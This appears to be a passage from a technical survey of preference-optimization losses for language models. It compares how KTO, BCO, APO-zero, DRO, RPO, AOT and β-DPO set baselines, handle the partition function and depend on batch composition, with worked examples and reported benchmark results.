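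KTO avoids averaging the log-ratios of matched prompts and responses, partly because the result depends on the mix of labels. BCO removes this dependence by averaging each class separately. If positives have a log-ratio of 20 nats and negatives −20, BCO's baseline δ is 0 whether a microbatch has three positives and one negative or the reverse.

When the data are paired, the shared δ is the average of the pairs' midpoints, but a particular pair can lie far from it. Suppose pair A has log-ratios of 20 and 0, and pair B has −30 and −50. Their midpoints are 10 and −40, so the shared δ is −15. BCO pushes on an example with strength βσ(−β[r − δ]) if it is positive and βσ(β[r − δ]) if it is negative.

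| Response | Log-ratio | Factor with the pair's own midpoint | Factor with the shared δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 20 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| A, rejected | 0 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| B, preferred | −30 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| B, rejected | −50 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The policy separates both pairs by the same 20 nats, but with the shared δ, most of the update pushes A's rejected response down and B's preferred response up, which brings the two prompts to the same level. DPO ignores such differences between prompts.

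The class midpoint is not always the best single constant. If the log-ratios in each class are normally distributed, with standard deviations s_w for positives and s_l for negatives, the constant that minimizes the average error term is the class midpoint plus β(s_l² − s_w²)/4. With β at 0.1, s_l at 30 and s_w at 10, this constant is 20 nats above the midpoint.

The moving average makes δ less noisy but also makes it lag behind the log-ratios. Suppose each step keeps a fraction ρ of the old δ and takes the rest from the new batch. If successive batches are independent, the standard deviation of δ falls to √((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) times that of a single batch. If the log-ratios drift steadily, δ trails them by ρ/(1−ρ) steps. For example, a single batch's midpoint might have a standard deviation of 5 nats while the log-ratios fall by 40 nats over 1,000 steps. With ρ at 0.9, the noise drops to 1.1 nats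 and the lag is 0.4 nats. With ρ at 0.99, the noise is 0.35 nats and the lag is 4 nats.

When log-ratios are falling, a lag of 4 nats leaves δ too high. If the positives are 10 nats above the true midpoint and the negatives 10 below it, the positives get 64% of the weight instead of half. Smoothing also makes an example's baseline depend less on the other examples in its batch. At ρ = 0.9, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the baseline, and earlier batches supply the rest.

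### Evidence for the shift

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues tested BCO on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses, then applied DPO, KTO, BCO or plain BCE, with β set to 0.1. GPT-4o judged the models' answers against the preferred responses in the test set. On two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases, while KTO and BCE generally did worse than DPO.

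BCO differs from KTO in its baseline and also replaces σ with log σ, which keeps the weight on badly misjudged examples, as in DPO. Comparing the two therefore does not isolate the effect of the baseline. BCE with δ fixed at 0 differs from BCO only in the shift, and BCO did notably better.

KTO's reference point was also zero for much of training. When Jung and colleagues logged it for Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, it fell to zero early and consistently. KTO and BCE then differed only in the shape of the loss, and their win rates were similar. The shift therefore probably explains most of BCO's lead over KTO in these experiments. This may not extend to reasoning, where Ethayarajh and colleagues found that switching KTO to log σ lowered performance by about ten points.

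Answer length is another possible explanation for the win rates. Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 283 tokens after training with BCE and 333 with BCO on UltraFeedback, and 324 and 417 on Capybara. AI judges often favor longer answers. The judge was instructed to ignore length, but Jung and colleagues note that length rose roughly in line with performance.

They also trained two models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness ratings, and tested them on two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares responses: AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

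| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.90 | 26.86 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| DPO | 25.99 | 29.50 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| KTO | 23.42 | 27.81 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| BCO | 28.61 | 31.37 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

BCO beat KTO on all four measures. Longer answers cannot explain its higher Arena-Hard score with Qwen, because its answers there were slightly shorter than KTO's. However, the Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about two points either way. These results also do not include BCE.

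The class weights may also have put KTO at a disadvantage on HelpSteer2, where only 38.65% of the examples were positive. Jung and colleagues corrected for this imbalance in BCO by sampling positives more often. For KTO, they report setting λ_U, the weight on negative examples, to 1.58. Unless this is a misprint, it gave the negatives, already the majority, about 2.5 times the total weight of the positives before the loss's own weighting.

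### When one class dominates the average

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, compared the KTO and BCO baselines on a task with much noisier labels. They trained Mistral-7B to write like a particular person, using that person's past texts as positive examples and other people's texts as negative ones. They scored the output by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the person actually wrote. BCO scored higher than KTO on all five writing tasks, averaging 0.333 against 0.324. But ordinary fine-tuning on the person's own texts averaged 0.338, so neither method gained anything overall from the negative examples. Ma and colleagues' own method, C-BPO, corrects the negative loss for traits that the person shares with other writers, and it averaged 0.359.

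C-BPO also changes the baseline. Ma and colleagues object that BCO averages positives and negatives jointly, which lets δ drift toward the larger class. They are right that a joint average has this problem. With positives at 20 nats, negatives at −20 and three negatives for every positive, the joint average is −10. At β = 0.1, the positives then get 6% of the total weight, although they are 25% of the examples. They would get 25% of the weight if δ were 0.

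The objection does not apply to BCO's formula as Jung and colleagues define it, because the formula gives each class average half the weight, however many examples the class has. But a small batch may contain only one class, and then the formula is undefined. If 38.65% of examples are positive, this happens in about one in six random batches of four examples.

Ma and colleagues keep a separate moving average for each class and use the midpoint of the two as the baseline, so a batch without positives leaves the positive average unchanged. They tested this by varying the number of negatives per positive from 0.5 to 1.5. With the standard estimate, scores dropped as the ratio moved away from 1. At 1.5 negatives per positive, with little of the person's writing to learn from, scores were lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Separate moving averages made the scores much less sensitive to the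 ratio, and the choice of estimate mattered less with enough data. Both versions used the same loss, so this is better evidence about baselines than the comparison of BCO with KTO. It does not show whether the improvement came from the smoothing or from separating the classes.

### An average over all prompts

Another option is to average the KL divergence over every prompt in the dataset. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, write KTO's objective this way when they adapt it to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, uses the log-ratio of a single step instead of the log-ratio of a whole response.

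In practice, Diffusion-KTO approximates the average over all prompts with KTO's shortcut, the clamped average over unrelated pairs in a batch. Li and colleagues trained on four processors with two images on each, and drew each image from the positive examples with probability 0.8. Two images drawn this way are both positive 64% of the time, so the mix of labels behind an estimate can vary sharply. They also set β to 5,000, so an error of 0.0004 nats in the baseline moves the argument of σ by 2.

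Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of Diffusion-DPO, a paired method, 69% of the time. This result reflects the whole method, so it is weak evidence about the baseline. In a small synthetic experiment, Li and colleagues varied the shape of the loss and found that σ worked best.

A true average over the dataset would have less noise, and so less of the upward bias that comes from clamping. In the earlier example where clamping noisy estimates raised the baseline by 4 nats, averaging 100 independent estimates before clamping would reduce the bias to 0.4 nats. But if the estimates still came from mismatched pairs, their other biases would remain. Removing those would require sampling responses from the policy for many prompts, and sampling again as the policy changed. All prompts would also still share one baseline, however much their KL divergences differed.

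### A baseline of zero

Fixing the baseline at zero avoids estimation altogether. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed this for paired data in a loss called APO-zero:

L = −σ(βr(x,y_w)) + σ(βr(x,y_l))

Each term of the loss depends on one response, so the loss is easy to split for unpaired data, as in Hugging Face's KTO trainer. With this unpaired version, the trainer no longer requires sequential data or a minimum of two examples per device.

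Apart from a constant, unpaired APO-zero is KTO with z0 set to 0 and equal class weights. The KTO experiment that removed z0 was in effect a test of this loss, and the removal lowered six benchmark scores by an average of 1.8 points. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared five training objectives, including KTO, on four paired datasets, an APO loss did best on each, though not necessarily APO-zero. Leaving out the KL estimate also saves computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a step without the estimate takes the equivalent of four forward passes, three for the policy and one for the reference model. Scoring the mismatched pairs with both models adds two more, or 50%.

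APO-zero always pushes positive examples above their original probability, which is a mistake if the policy already writes better responses than those examples. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback. When the policy is better, they propose APO-down, which needs paired data because it lowers the probability of the preferred response while widening its lead over the rejected one.

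A fixed zero also affects stability, and the effect depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose a positive example starts at 10 nats and a negative one at −10, and both then fall by 40 nats. The table shows their gradient factors after the fall, at β = 0.1.

| Loss and baseline | Positive at −30 | Negative at −50 |
|---|---|---|
| σ, baseline 0 (APO-zero) | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| log σ, baseline 0 (BCE) | 0.953 | 0.007 |
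| log σ, baseline −40 (BCO) | 0.269 | 0.269 |

BCE counteracts the drift because the positive example now gets nearly all the weight and pushes the log-ratios back up. APO-zero also shifts relative weight toward the positive example, but both examples have lost most of their influence. In BCO, the baseline has fallen with the log-ratios, so the weights are unchanged and nothing counteracts the drift.

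Jung and colleagues consider the resistance harmful. The average log-ratio over responses from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), so it must become negative as the policy changes. They argue that a baseline clamped at zero holds this average near zero and keeps the policy too close to the reference model. Their measurements support this argument. The divergence leveled off at a low value with BCE and KTO, and reached similar, higher values with BCO and DPO.

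The argument requires the dataset to resemble the reference model's outputs. Jung and colleagues encouraged this by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but data from another model might not be similar enough. Moving farther from the reference model is also not a benefit in itself. A baseline that falls with the log-ratios allows preferred responses to become less likely than at the start, as can happen in DPO.

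Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) keeps the zero baseline but stops positive log-ratios from rising without limit. For a pair, its loss is

L = −log σ(βr(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−βr(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−βr(x,y_l))

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives log 2 as the best value of βr(x,y_w) taken on its own, which is a log-ratio of 6.9 nats at β = 0.1. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Arena-Hard, NCA scored 29.64 with Llama and 48.98 with Qwen, less than two points behind BCO both times. But NCA needs several responses to each prompt, so it cannot learn from isolated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

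### A learned value for each prompt

All of these baselines ignore differences between prompts. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, instead learn a baseline for each prompt, by estimating the term that DPO cancels. The best policy satisfies

R(x,y) − V(x) = βr(x,y)

where V(x) is β log Z(x). Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains the policy together with a separate value network for V, and penalizes any gap between the two sides:

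L_DRO = ½ E[(R(x,y) − V(x) − βr(x,y))²]

The reward R can be a numerical score, or simply 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down.

A single constant could replace V only if V were the same for every prompt. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. V is then 0.03 for a hard prompt, where the reference model gives a good response 1% of the time, and 1.00 for an easy prompt, where it does so 99% of the time. A thumbs-up therefore carries much more information on the hard prompt.

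The value network has to be updated as the policy changes. In the two-response example that introduced DPO, the rewards are 1 and 0 and the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5. If both responses are equally common in the data, the best V for the untrained policy is their average reward, 0.5. As the policy approaches its optimum, the best V rises to 0.717.

Errors in V change the policy that training converges to, whereas in on-policy reinforcement learning a wrong baseline only adds noise. With V fixed at 0 in the same example, the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73 instead of the correct 0.88. With V fixed at 2, the probability is 0.99.

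Richemond and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let π_V be the policy that results from a fixed V, μ the distribution that produced the data, and V′ the best value function for π_V. Then

|log[π_V(y|x)/π_opt(y|x)]| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V′(x) − V(x))(1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

The error disappears if V is accurate or if the data match the policy's own output. With V at 0 in the example, the bound is 1.02 nats and the largest actual error is 0.83.

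DRO can also fail when each prompt has only one response, which is common in unpaired data. A flexible value network could memorize every training example's label. With V(x) = 1 for each thumbs-up and 0 for each thumbs-down, the loss is zero, so training no longer changes the policy. Richemond and colleagues' proof that the optimum is unique excludes this case by assuming that the data cover every response the reference model can produce. With real data, DRO depends on the value network generalizing across similar prompts.

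In the DRO paper's experiments on UltraFeedback, DRO significantly outperformed KTO with T5 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. DRO also replaces σ with a squared error, so this result does not isolate the effect of the learned baseline. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) develops the approach for multi-step reasoning. Its method trains a value network alongside the language model using the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value at one step of a response to the value at the next.

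### The options compared

| Baseline | Source of the estimate | Bias | Noise | Lag | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO's reference point | Mismatched pairs in the microbatch | Either direction; the clamp raises it | High in small microbatches | None | A forward pass through both models |
| BCO, single batch | Average log-ratio of each class in the batch | Ignores differences between prompts | High in small batches; undefined if a class is missing | None | Almost none |
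| BCO, moving average | The same averages over recent batches | Ignores differences between prompts | Low | Grows with the length of the average | Almost none |
| KL average over all prompts | Policy samples for many prompts | Ignores differences between prompts | Low with many samples | Grows between updates | Generating the samples |
| Zero (APO-zero) | None | Ignores all changes in the policy | None | None, because it never changes | None |
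| Learned value (DRO) | A network trained on prompts and rewards | Depends on how well the network generalizes | Depends on the network's training | The network trails the policy | Training a second network |

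## Comparing responses across prompts in the same batch

A batch of eight DPO pairs contains eight positive and eight negative responses, which could form 64 comparisons. DPO uses only the eight in which both responses answer the same prompt. Some losses also compare responses to different prompts, and others use the whole batch to set each pair's weight.

### Every positive against every negative

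Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, start from the idea that people learn by comparing good and bad answers to related questions, as well as to the same question. Their method, RPO, arranges the batch as a matrix with a row for each positive response and a column for each negative one. The entry in row i and column j is a difference between two log-ratios:

Δ_ij = r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_j, y_j⁻)

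With M pairs, the matrix is M by M, and its diagonal holds DPO's comparisons. With M positives and N negatives from unpaired data, it is M by N, and usually no entry compares two responses to the same prompt. The loss averages over the whole matrix:

L_RPO = −(1/MN) Σ_i Σ_j log σ(ω_ij β Δ_ij)

Yin and colleagues tried three formulas for the weights ω_ij:

- Uniform: ω_ij = 1/N
- Diagonal emphasis (paired data only): ω_ii = α, and ω_ij = (1 − α)/(M − 1) for the other entries
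- Similarity: ω_ij = exp(−d_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik/τ)

In the similarity formula, d_ij is the cosine distance between the two prompts' embeddings, which are vectors that a small language model produces to represent their meaning. The distance is 0 for identical prompts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. A lower τ concentrates the weight on the most similar prompts. In all three formulas, the weights in each row sum to 1.

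RPO always scores a response given its own prompt. In the paper's example, one prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and another asks why sunlight matters to plants. The loss only favors giving the good photosynthesis answer a higher log-ratio than the poor sunlight answer. It never uses the probability of the poor sunlight answer given the photosynthesis prompt, although Yin and colleagues write that RPO treats that answer as less suitable for the photosynthesis question too.

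A loss could instead score the borrowed response given the new prompt, so that both responses share a prompt. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) uses such batch negatives as one source of negative examples. However, they may be too easy for the model to learn much from. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) ranks negatives by difficulty and places a response to a related prompt only one level above a random, unrelated response. The hardest negatives in its ranking are wrong answers that the model generates for the same prompt at a low sampling temperature.

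### A batch of two prompts

Suppose β is 0.1 and a batch holds two pairs. The log-ratios of the positive and negative responses are 12 and 4 nats for prompt 1, and −6 and −14 nats for prompt 2, so the gap within each pair is 8 nats. The table gives the coefficient on each comparison's gradient, ω_ij σ(−ω_ij β Δ_ij), leaving out the factors that all entries share. For the similarity weights, the distance between the prompts is 0.4 and τ is 0.5, so comparisons within a prompt get a weight of 0.69 and comparisons across prompts get 0.31.

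| Comparison | Δ (nats) | Uniform | Diagonal emphasis, α = 0.8 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1, negative 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Positive 1, negative 2 | 26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Positive 2, negative 1 | −10 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Positive 2, negative 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

DPO would push equally hard on both pairs. With uniform weights, RPO pushes positive 2 up with a total strength of 0.51 and positive 1 with 0.31. It also pushes negative 1 down harder than negative 2. The update therefore brings the two prompts toward the same level, as BCO's shared baseline does. The other two weightings reduce this effect but do not remove it.

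### The partition function no longer cancels

Whether the two prompts should be at the same level depends on Z(x), which cancels only within a pair. For the best policy, the difference in reward between a positive response to one prompt and a negative response to another is

R(x_i, y_i⁺) − R(x_j, y_j⁻) = βΔ_ij + β[log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)]

RPO leaves out the second term. Suppose the log-ratios in the example come from the best policy, and the two positive responses have equal rewards, as do the two negative ones. The 18-nat gap between the prompts then comes entirely from log Z, which is higher for prompt 2 because the reference model already answers it better. Adding the missing term would change both the 26 and the −10 to 8, matching the other two comparisons. Without the term, RPO treats the gap between the prompts as an error to correct.

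Yin and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that the similarity weights make it harmless. They reason that similar prompts should have close values of Z, while dissimilar prompts get a small weight, which keeps the effect of the error small.

The claim about similar prompts is doubtful, because two arithmetic questions can share most of their words but differ greatly in difficulty. With rewards of 1 and 0, as in the DRO example, and β at 0.1, log Z is 5.4 if the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time and 10.0 if it answers correctly 99% of the time. Paired judgments cannot test the claim, because they do not depend on Z.

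The argument about different prompts is partly right, because a small weight shrinks the whole comparison. But the weight multiplies Δ_ij and the error in log Z equally, so the error stays just as large relative to the signal. If an unrelated prompt has a weight of 0.07, an 18-nat error moves the σ factor only from 0.50 to 0.47, but an 18-nat difference in log-ratios has no more effect. The error is harmless here because the comparison barely uses the other prompt's log-ratio.

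When the weights are that small, each entry pushes its positive up and its negative down with nearly constant strength. With uniform weights and paired data, Σ_i Σ_j Δ_ij equals M Σ_i Δ_ii, so these pushes add up to the gradient of a linear loss on DPO's own pairs, and the comparisons between prompts drop out of the update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the same linear objective as the limit of a rescaled DPO loss when β goes to zero, and describes it as useful but less regularized.

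The similarity weights are also relative, because each row sums to one. If a row has eight equally distant prompts, each gets a weight of 1/8, whether the distances are all 0.1 or all 1. Paired data always include one prompt at distance 0, which gets a large share of the weight. Unpaired data have no such prompt, so a batch of unrelated prompts gets nearly uniform weights.

*Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an adaptation of RPO to image generation that shares several of its authors, moves the weight outside the logarithm and reports that this worked better. The loss for an entry becomes −ω_ij log σ(βΔ_ij). Suppose a comparison has a weight of 0.1, its two responses are already 40 nats apart, and β is 0.1. The σ factor in the gradient is 0.40 with the weight inside the logarithm, which keeps the gradient large relative to the weight, and 0.02 with the weight outside. The change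 restores the normal slowdown on well-separated responses, but an error in log Z then has its full effect on σ.

A more direct remedy is to estimate Z(x). Yin and colleagues suggest using a neural network for this in future work, which would be close to DRO's use of a value network. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) instead transforms the reward so that Z has a known value. If a response's reward is its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, the reference model's rewards are spread evenly over that range. Z(x) is then β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, and log Z is 7.7 when β is 0.1. A constant log Z would also cancel when comparing responses to different prompts, but computing the ranks requires a numerical reward and samples from the reference model.

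### How much of RPO's gain comes from other prompts?

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts with the preferred responses in the test set.

| Method | Win rate | Wins out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26% | 185 |
| RPO, uniform weights | 68.36% | 175 |
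| RPO, diagonal emphasis (α = 0.8) | 69.92% | 179 |
| RPO, similarity weights, unpaired | 75.00% | 192 |
| RPO, similarity weights, paired | 78.52% | 201 |

Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two win rates is nearly 4 points if the results are independent. So no version of RPO is clearly different from DPO on this test alone. But paired RPO with similarity weights also beat DPO by 5.1 points with LLaMA2-7B, by 9.4 points with LLaMA2-13B, and by 8.0 points with Mistral on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. On a summarization dataset, it led by 1.2 points. Together, these results make a real advantage over DPO likely. The unpaired version is less consistent. It beat KTO by 13.9 points with Mistral but trailed it by 6.5 points with LLaMA2-7B.

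Yin and colleagues conclude that comparisons between closely related prompts are extremely valuable, but the weights give a reason to doubt this. A random group of eight prompts from a large dataset will often contain no two that are closely related. If the other seven prompts are all at distance 1 and τ is 0.5, the matching prompt gets a weight of 0.51 and each of the others gets 0.07. These are the same weights as diagonal emphasis with α = 0.51. Diagonal emphasis with α = 0.8 scored 8.6 points lower, although it gives unrelated prompts even less weight.

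Another possible explanation is that RPO lowers the effective β. Because the weight is inside σ, a matched pair with a weight of 0.51 has an effective β of 0.051 instead of 0.1. DPO also did better at lower values of β in the same paper's tests, winning 58.59% at 0.8, 64.85% at 0.5 and 72.26% at 0.1, the lowest value tried. RPO won 63.67% at β = 0.8 and 68.36% at 0.5, where a weight of 0.51 would give matched pairs an effective β of about 0.41 and 0.26. Linear interpolation between DPO's scores gives about 67% and 69% at those effective values, so RPO shows no advantage there once the effective β is equal. A DPO run at β = 0.05 would test whether the same is true of the main result.

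The result for uniform weights is also hard to interpret, because the paper's text sets these weights to 1/N but the code in its appendix sets them to 1. With eight examples per GPU, the effective β would be 0.0125 with the text's weights and 0.1 with the code's. If the run used the code's weights, the missing log Z terms had eight times as much effect on σ as they would have had with the text's weights.

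*GAW-PO* (2026) uses data from other prompts but does not compare log-ratios, so it does not involve Z(x). It compares the gradient of each token in a rejected response with the gradient of the paired preferred response and with an average over all preferred responses in the dataset. It protects tokens that align with either from the downward push. Replacing the single average with four clusters, to separate different kinds of good behavior, raised the overall benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94.

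### Larger matrices

RPO builds a separate matrix on each GPU. With eight examples on each of eight GPUs, a batch of 64 pairs yields 512 comparisons out of a possible 4,096. Yin and colleagues varied the number of examples per GPU and found that the win rate rose with it:

| Examples per GPU | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 71.48% | 74.60% | 74.61% | 78.52% |

They attribute the trend to the richer comparisons in a larger matrix, but the total batch size also changed in at least one run. Eight GPUs with eight examples each give the stated total of 64. Runs with two or four examples per GPU could also reach 64 through gradient accumulation, but a run with six could not, because each forward pass covers 48 examples and 64 is not a multiple of 48. The paper does not give the total for each run. Without accumulation, the totals would be 16, 32, 48 and 64, and the run with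 the smallest total would take four times as many optimizer steps as the run with the largest in the single pass through the data.

A larger matrix also lowers the effective β. If the other prompts are unrelated, a matched pair has a weight of 0.88 with two examples per GPU and 0.51 with eight. The experiment therefore varied the number of comparisons, the effective β and possibly the number of steps at the same time. The gap between the smallest and largest runs is 18 wins out of 256, or just under two standard errors.

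### Matching by rank

Sorting is another way to choose which responses to compare. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, aim for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that one distribution is at least as high as another at every quantile. The median positive log-ratio should be above the median negative one, for example, and the same should hold at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Their method, AOT, sorts the positive and negative log-ratios in a batch separately and compares those of equal rank. If u_(k) is the k-th smallest positive log-ratio, v_(k) is the k-th smallest negative one and there are b of each, the loss is

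L_AOT = −(1/b) Σ_k log σ(β[u_(k) − v_(k)])

In the two-prompt batch, the sorted positives are −6 and 12 and the sorted negatives are −14 and 4. AOT compares −6 with −14 and 12 with 4, and both differences are 8. The average loss is 0.37. The opposite matching has differences of 26 and −10 and would give an average loss of 0.69. In general, when the loss is convex, matching by rank gives the lowest total loss of any one-to-one matching.

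Here the sorting also recovers the original pairs. A prompt with a high Z lowers the log-ratios of both its positive and negative responses, so they tend to have similar ranks. Matching by rank can therefore remove much of the difference between prompts that remains under uniform RPO. This depends on the positives and negatives coming from similar mixes of prompts, since a difference in topic could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in quality.

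AOT also has a version for paired data. It sorts the policy's margins, log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x), and compares them with the sorted margins of the reference model. Z(x) cancels within each margin, but one pair's gain can hide another's loss. Suppose the reference margins are −20 and 20, and training changes them to 25 and −15. DPO would measure a gain of 45 nats on the first pair and a loss of 35 on the second. AOT compares −15 with −20 and 25 with 20, so it measures a gain of 5 nats at both ranks.

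Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a version of Mistral, on UltraFeedback. They repeated training and evaluation four times with different random seeds and used Llama-3-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 48.1 | 0.35 |
| AOT, paired | 46.8 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| DPO | 39.2 | 2.35 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 1.23 |
| Before training | 28.8 | – |

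Unpaired AOT and DPO use the same logistic function and differ only in which responses they compare, so the 8.9-point gap is good evidence that the matching matters. Surprisingly, discarding the true pairs helped. With β at 0.01, as in these experiments, σ is nearly linear for small differences, so the matching has almost no effect on the gradient. The methods can therefore diverge only after some log-ratios have grown large. Unpaired AOT also beat DPO and KTO on AlpacaEval with four other models. The gains did not extend to mathematics, where Merlinite scored 51.8 on GSM8K with unpaired AOT, 52.0 with DPO and 53.9 with KTO.

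On data that were unpaired to begin with, how AOT compared with KTO depended on the dataset. With HelpSteer, the two methods were within a point of each other on all six benchmarks. With BeaverTails, a safety dataset, AOT scored 56.3 and KTO scored 43.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

AOT couples the examples in a batch because each example's rank depends on the others. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the bias in AOT's gradient disappears as the batch grows if the log-ratios and their gradients are bounded. In their tests, scores rose with the number of examples per GPU, up to the memory limit of 35.

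*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also compares groups of responses, but both groups answer the same prompt. Its multi-sample version of DPO replaces each log-ratio with the average over a group, and Z(x) still cancels. The method suits properties that no single response can have, such as diversity. If a user asks for a random digit, neither 3 nor 5 is better, but a varied set of digits is better than a set of sevens.

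Small groups bias these losses because the average log-ratio is noisy and the loss is nonlinear. For IPO's squared loss, Wang and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the variance of each group's average. If log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats and each group has four responses, they subtract 100/4 + 100/4 = 50 squared nats. They offer no unbiased estimator for the DPO version.

### Setting β from the batch

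β-DPO keeps DPO's pairs but lets the batch determine β. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best β depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. With pairs of similar quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, from 42% to 33%. With very different responses, a higher β tended to help.

They measure each pair by M_i = β_0[r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)], where β_0 is the usual β, and set

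β_batch = β_0[1 + α(M̄ − M_0)]

Here M̄ is the batch average of M_i, M_0 is a moving average over recent batches, and α (unrelated to RPO's α) controls the sensitivity. A filter first keeps 80% of the pairs in the batch, choosing at random but favoring those with M_i close to M_0. This removes some pairs that the policy already separates easily, and some with strongly negative margins that may be mislabeled.

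Suppose β_0 is 0.1, α is 1 and M_0 is 0.5. A batch with an average of 0.9 gets a β of 0.14, and one with an average of 0.1 gets 0.06. The table shows how strongly DPO updates the model on the same pair in each batch.

| Pair's current difference (nats) | Push at β = 0.06 | Push at β = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |

Wu and colleagues describe a low β as aggressive and a high β as cautious. This holds for the 40-nat pair but is backwards for the other two, because β both multiplies the gradient and determines how soon it fades. Kruzhilov found that the size of the first gradient in DPO training was proportional to β within about 2% over a 20-fold range. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it was also low at much smaller values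 of β. Optimizers such as Adam partly hide this effect.

On Anthropic-HH, β-DPO raised the win rates of all three Pythia models.

| Model | DPO | Batch-level β only | β-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 26.19 | 27.15 | 30.18 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.78 | 43.51 | 48.67 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.51 | 55.19 | 57.07 |

The gains are 4 to 6 percentage points, which the paper reports as more than 10% relative to DPO's win rate. For the two smaller models, changing β without filtering added less than a point. On AlpacaEval 2, which was run with larger models, β-DPO raised the length-corrected score from 20.98 to 23.56 for Mistral-7B and from 40.44 to 43.38 for Llama-3-8B.

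Wu and colleagues also tried giving each pair its own β using the same formula. In a dataset where 40% of the pairs had very different responses, the win rate was 29.15% with ordinary DPO, 34.92% with a β for each batch and 16.82% with a β for each pair. They attribute the low win rate with a β for each pair to outliers. Outliers may have this effect because the formula can make β negative, which reverses the preference. If M_i has a standard deviation of 1 and α is 1, about 16% of pairs would get a negative β, unless the code prevents it. The average M_i of 64 random pairs has a standard deviation of 0.125, so a batch's β would almost never be negative.

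By the same reasoning, the β for a random batch would rarely differ from β_0 by more than 25%, which makes a 3.7-point gain for Pythia-2.8B hard to explain. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) gives the formula without the factor β_0 in the margin. That would make β ten times as sensitive when β_0 is 0.1, and β would often be negative even for whole batches.

Rho objects to these negative values, to discarding data through filtering, and to using one β for easy and hard pairs alike. His method, MADPO, first trains a reward model, then uses its margins to give each pair a fixed positive weight, above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for easy ones. In a summarization task with a 7-billion-parameter model, MADPO's net win rate was about 5% better than β-DPO's at standard sampling temperatures. MADPO's weights are bounded and do not change with the policy, so this result is consistent with the poor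 result for a separate β for each pair. *SP^2DPO* (2026) fixes a β for each pair before training, based on an analysis of the responses' meaning. Both methods adapt to individual pairs while keeping the loss separable.

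## Batch size, microbatches and gradient noise

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests gradient accumulation as a substitute for a larger batch in DPO. This works only when the loss is separable across examples. When one device accumulates gradients over eight microbatches of 4, KTO uses eight baselines computed from four examples each instead of one computed from 32, which changes the update.

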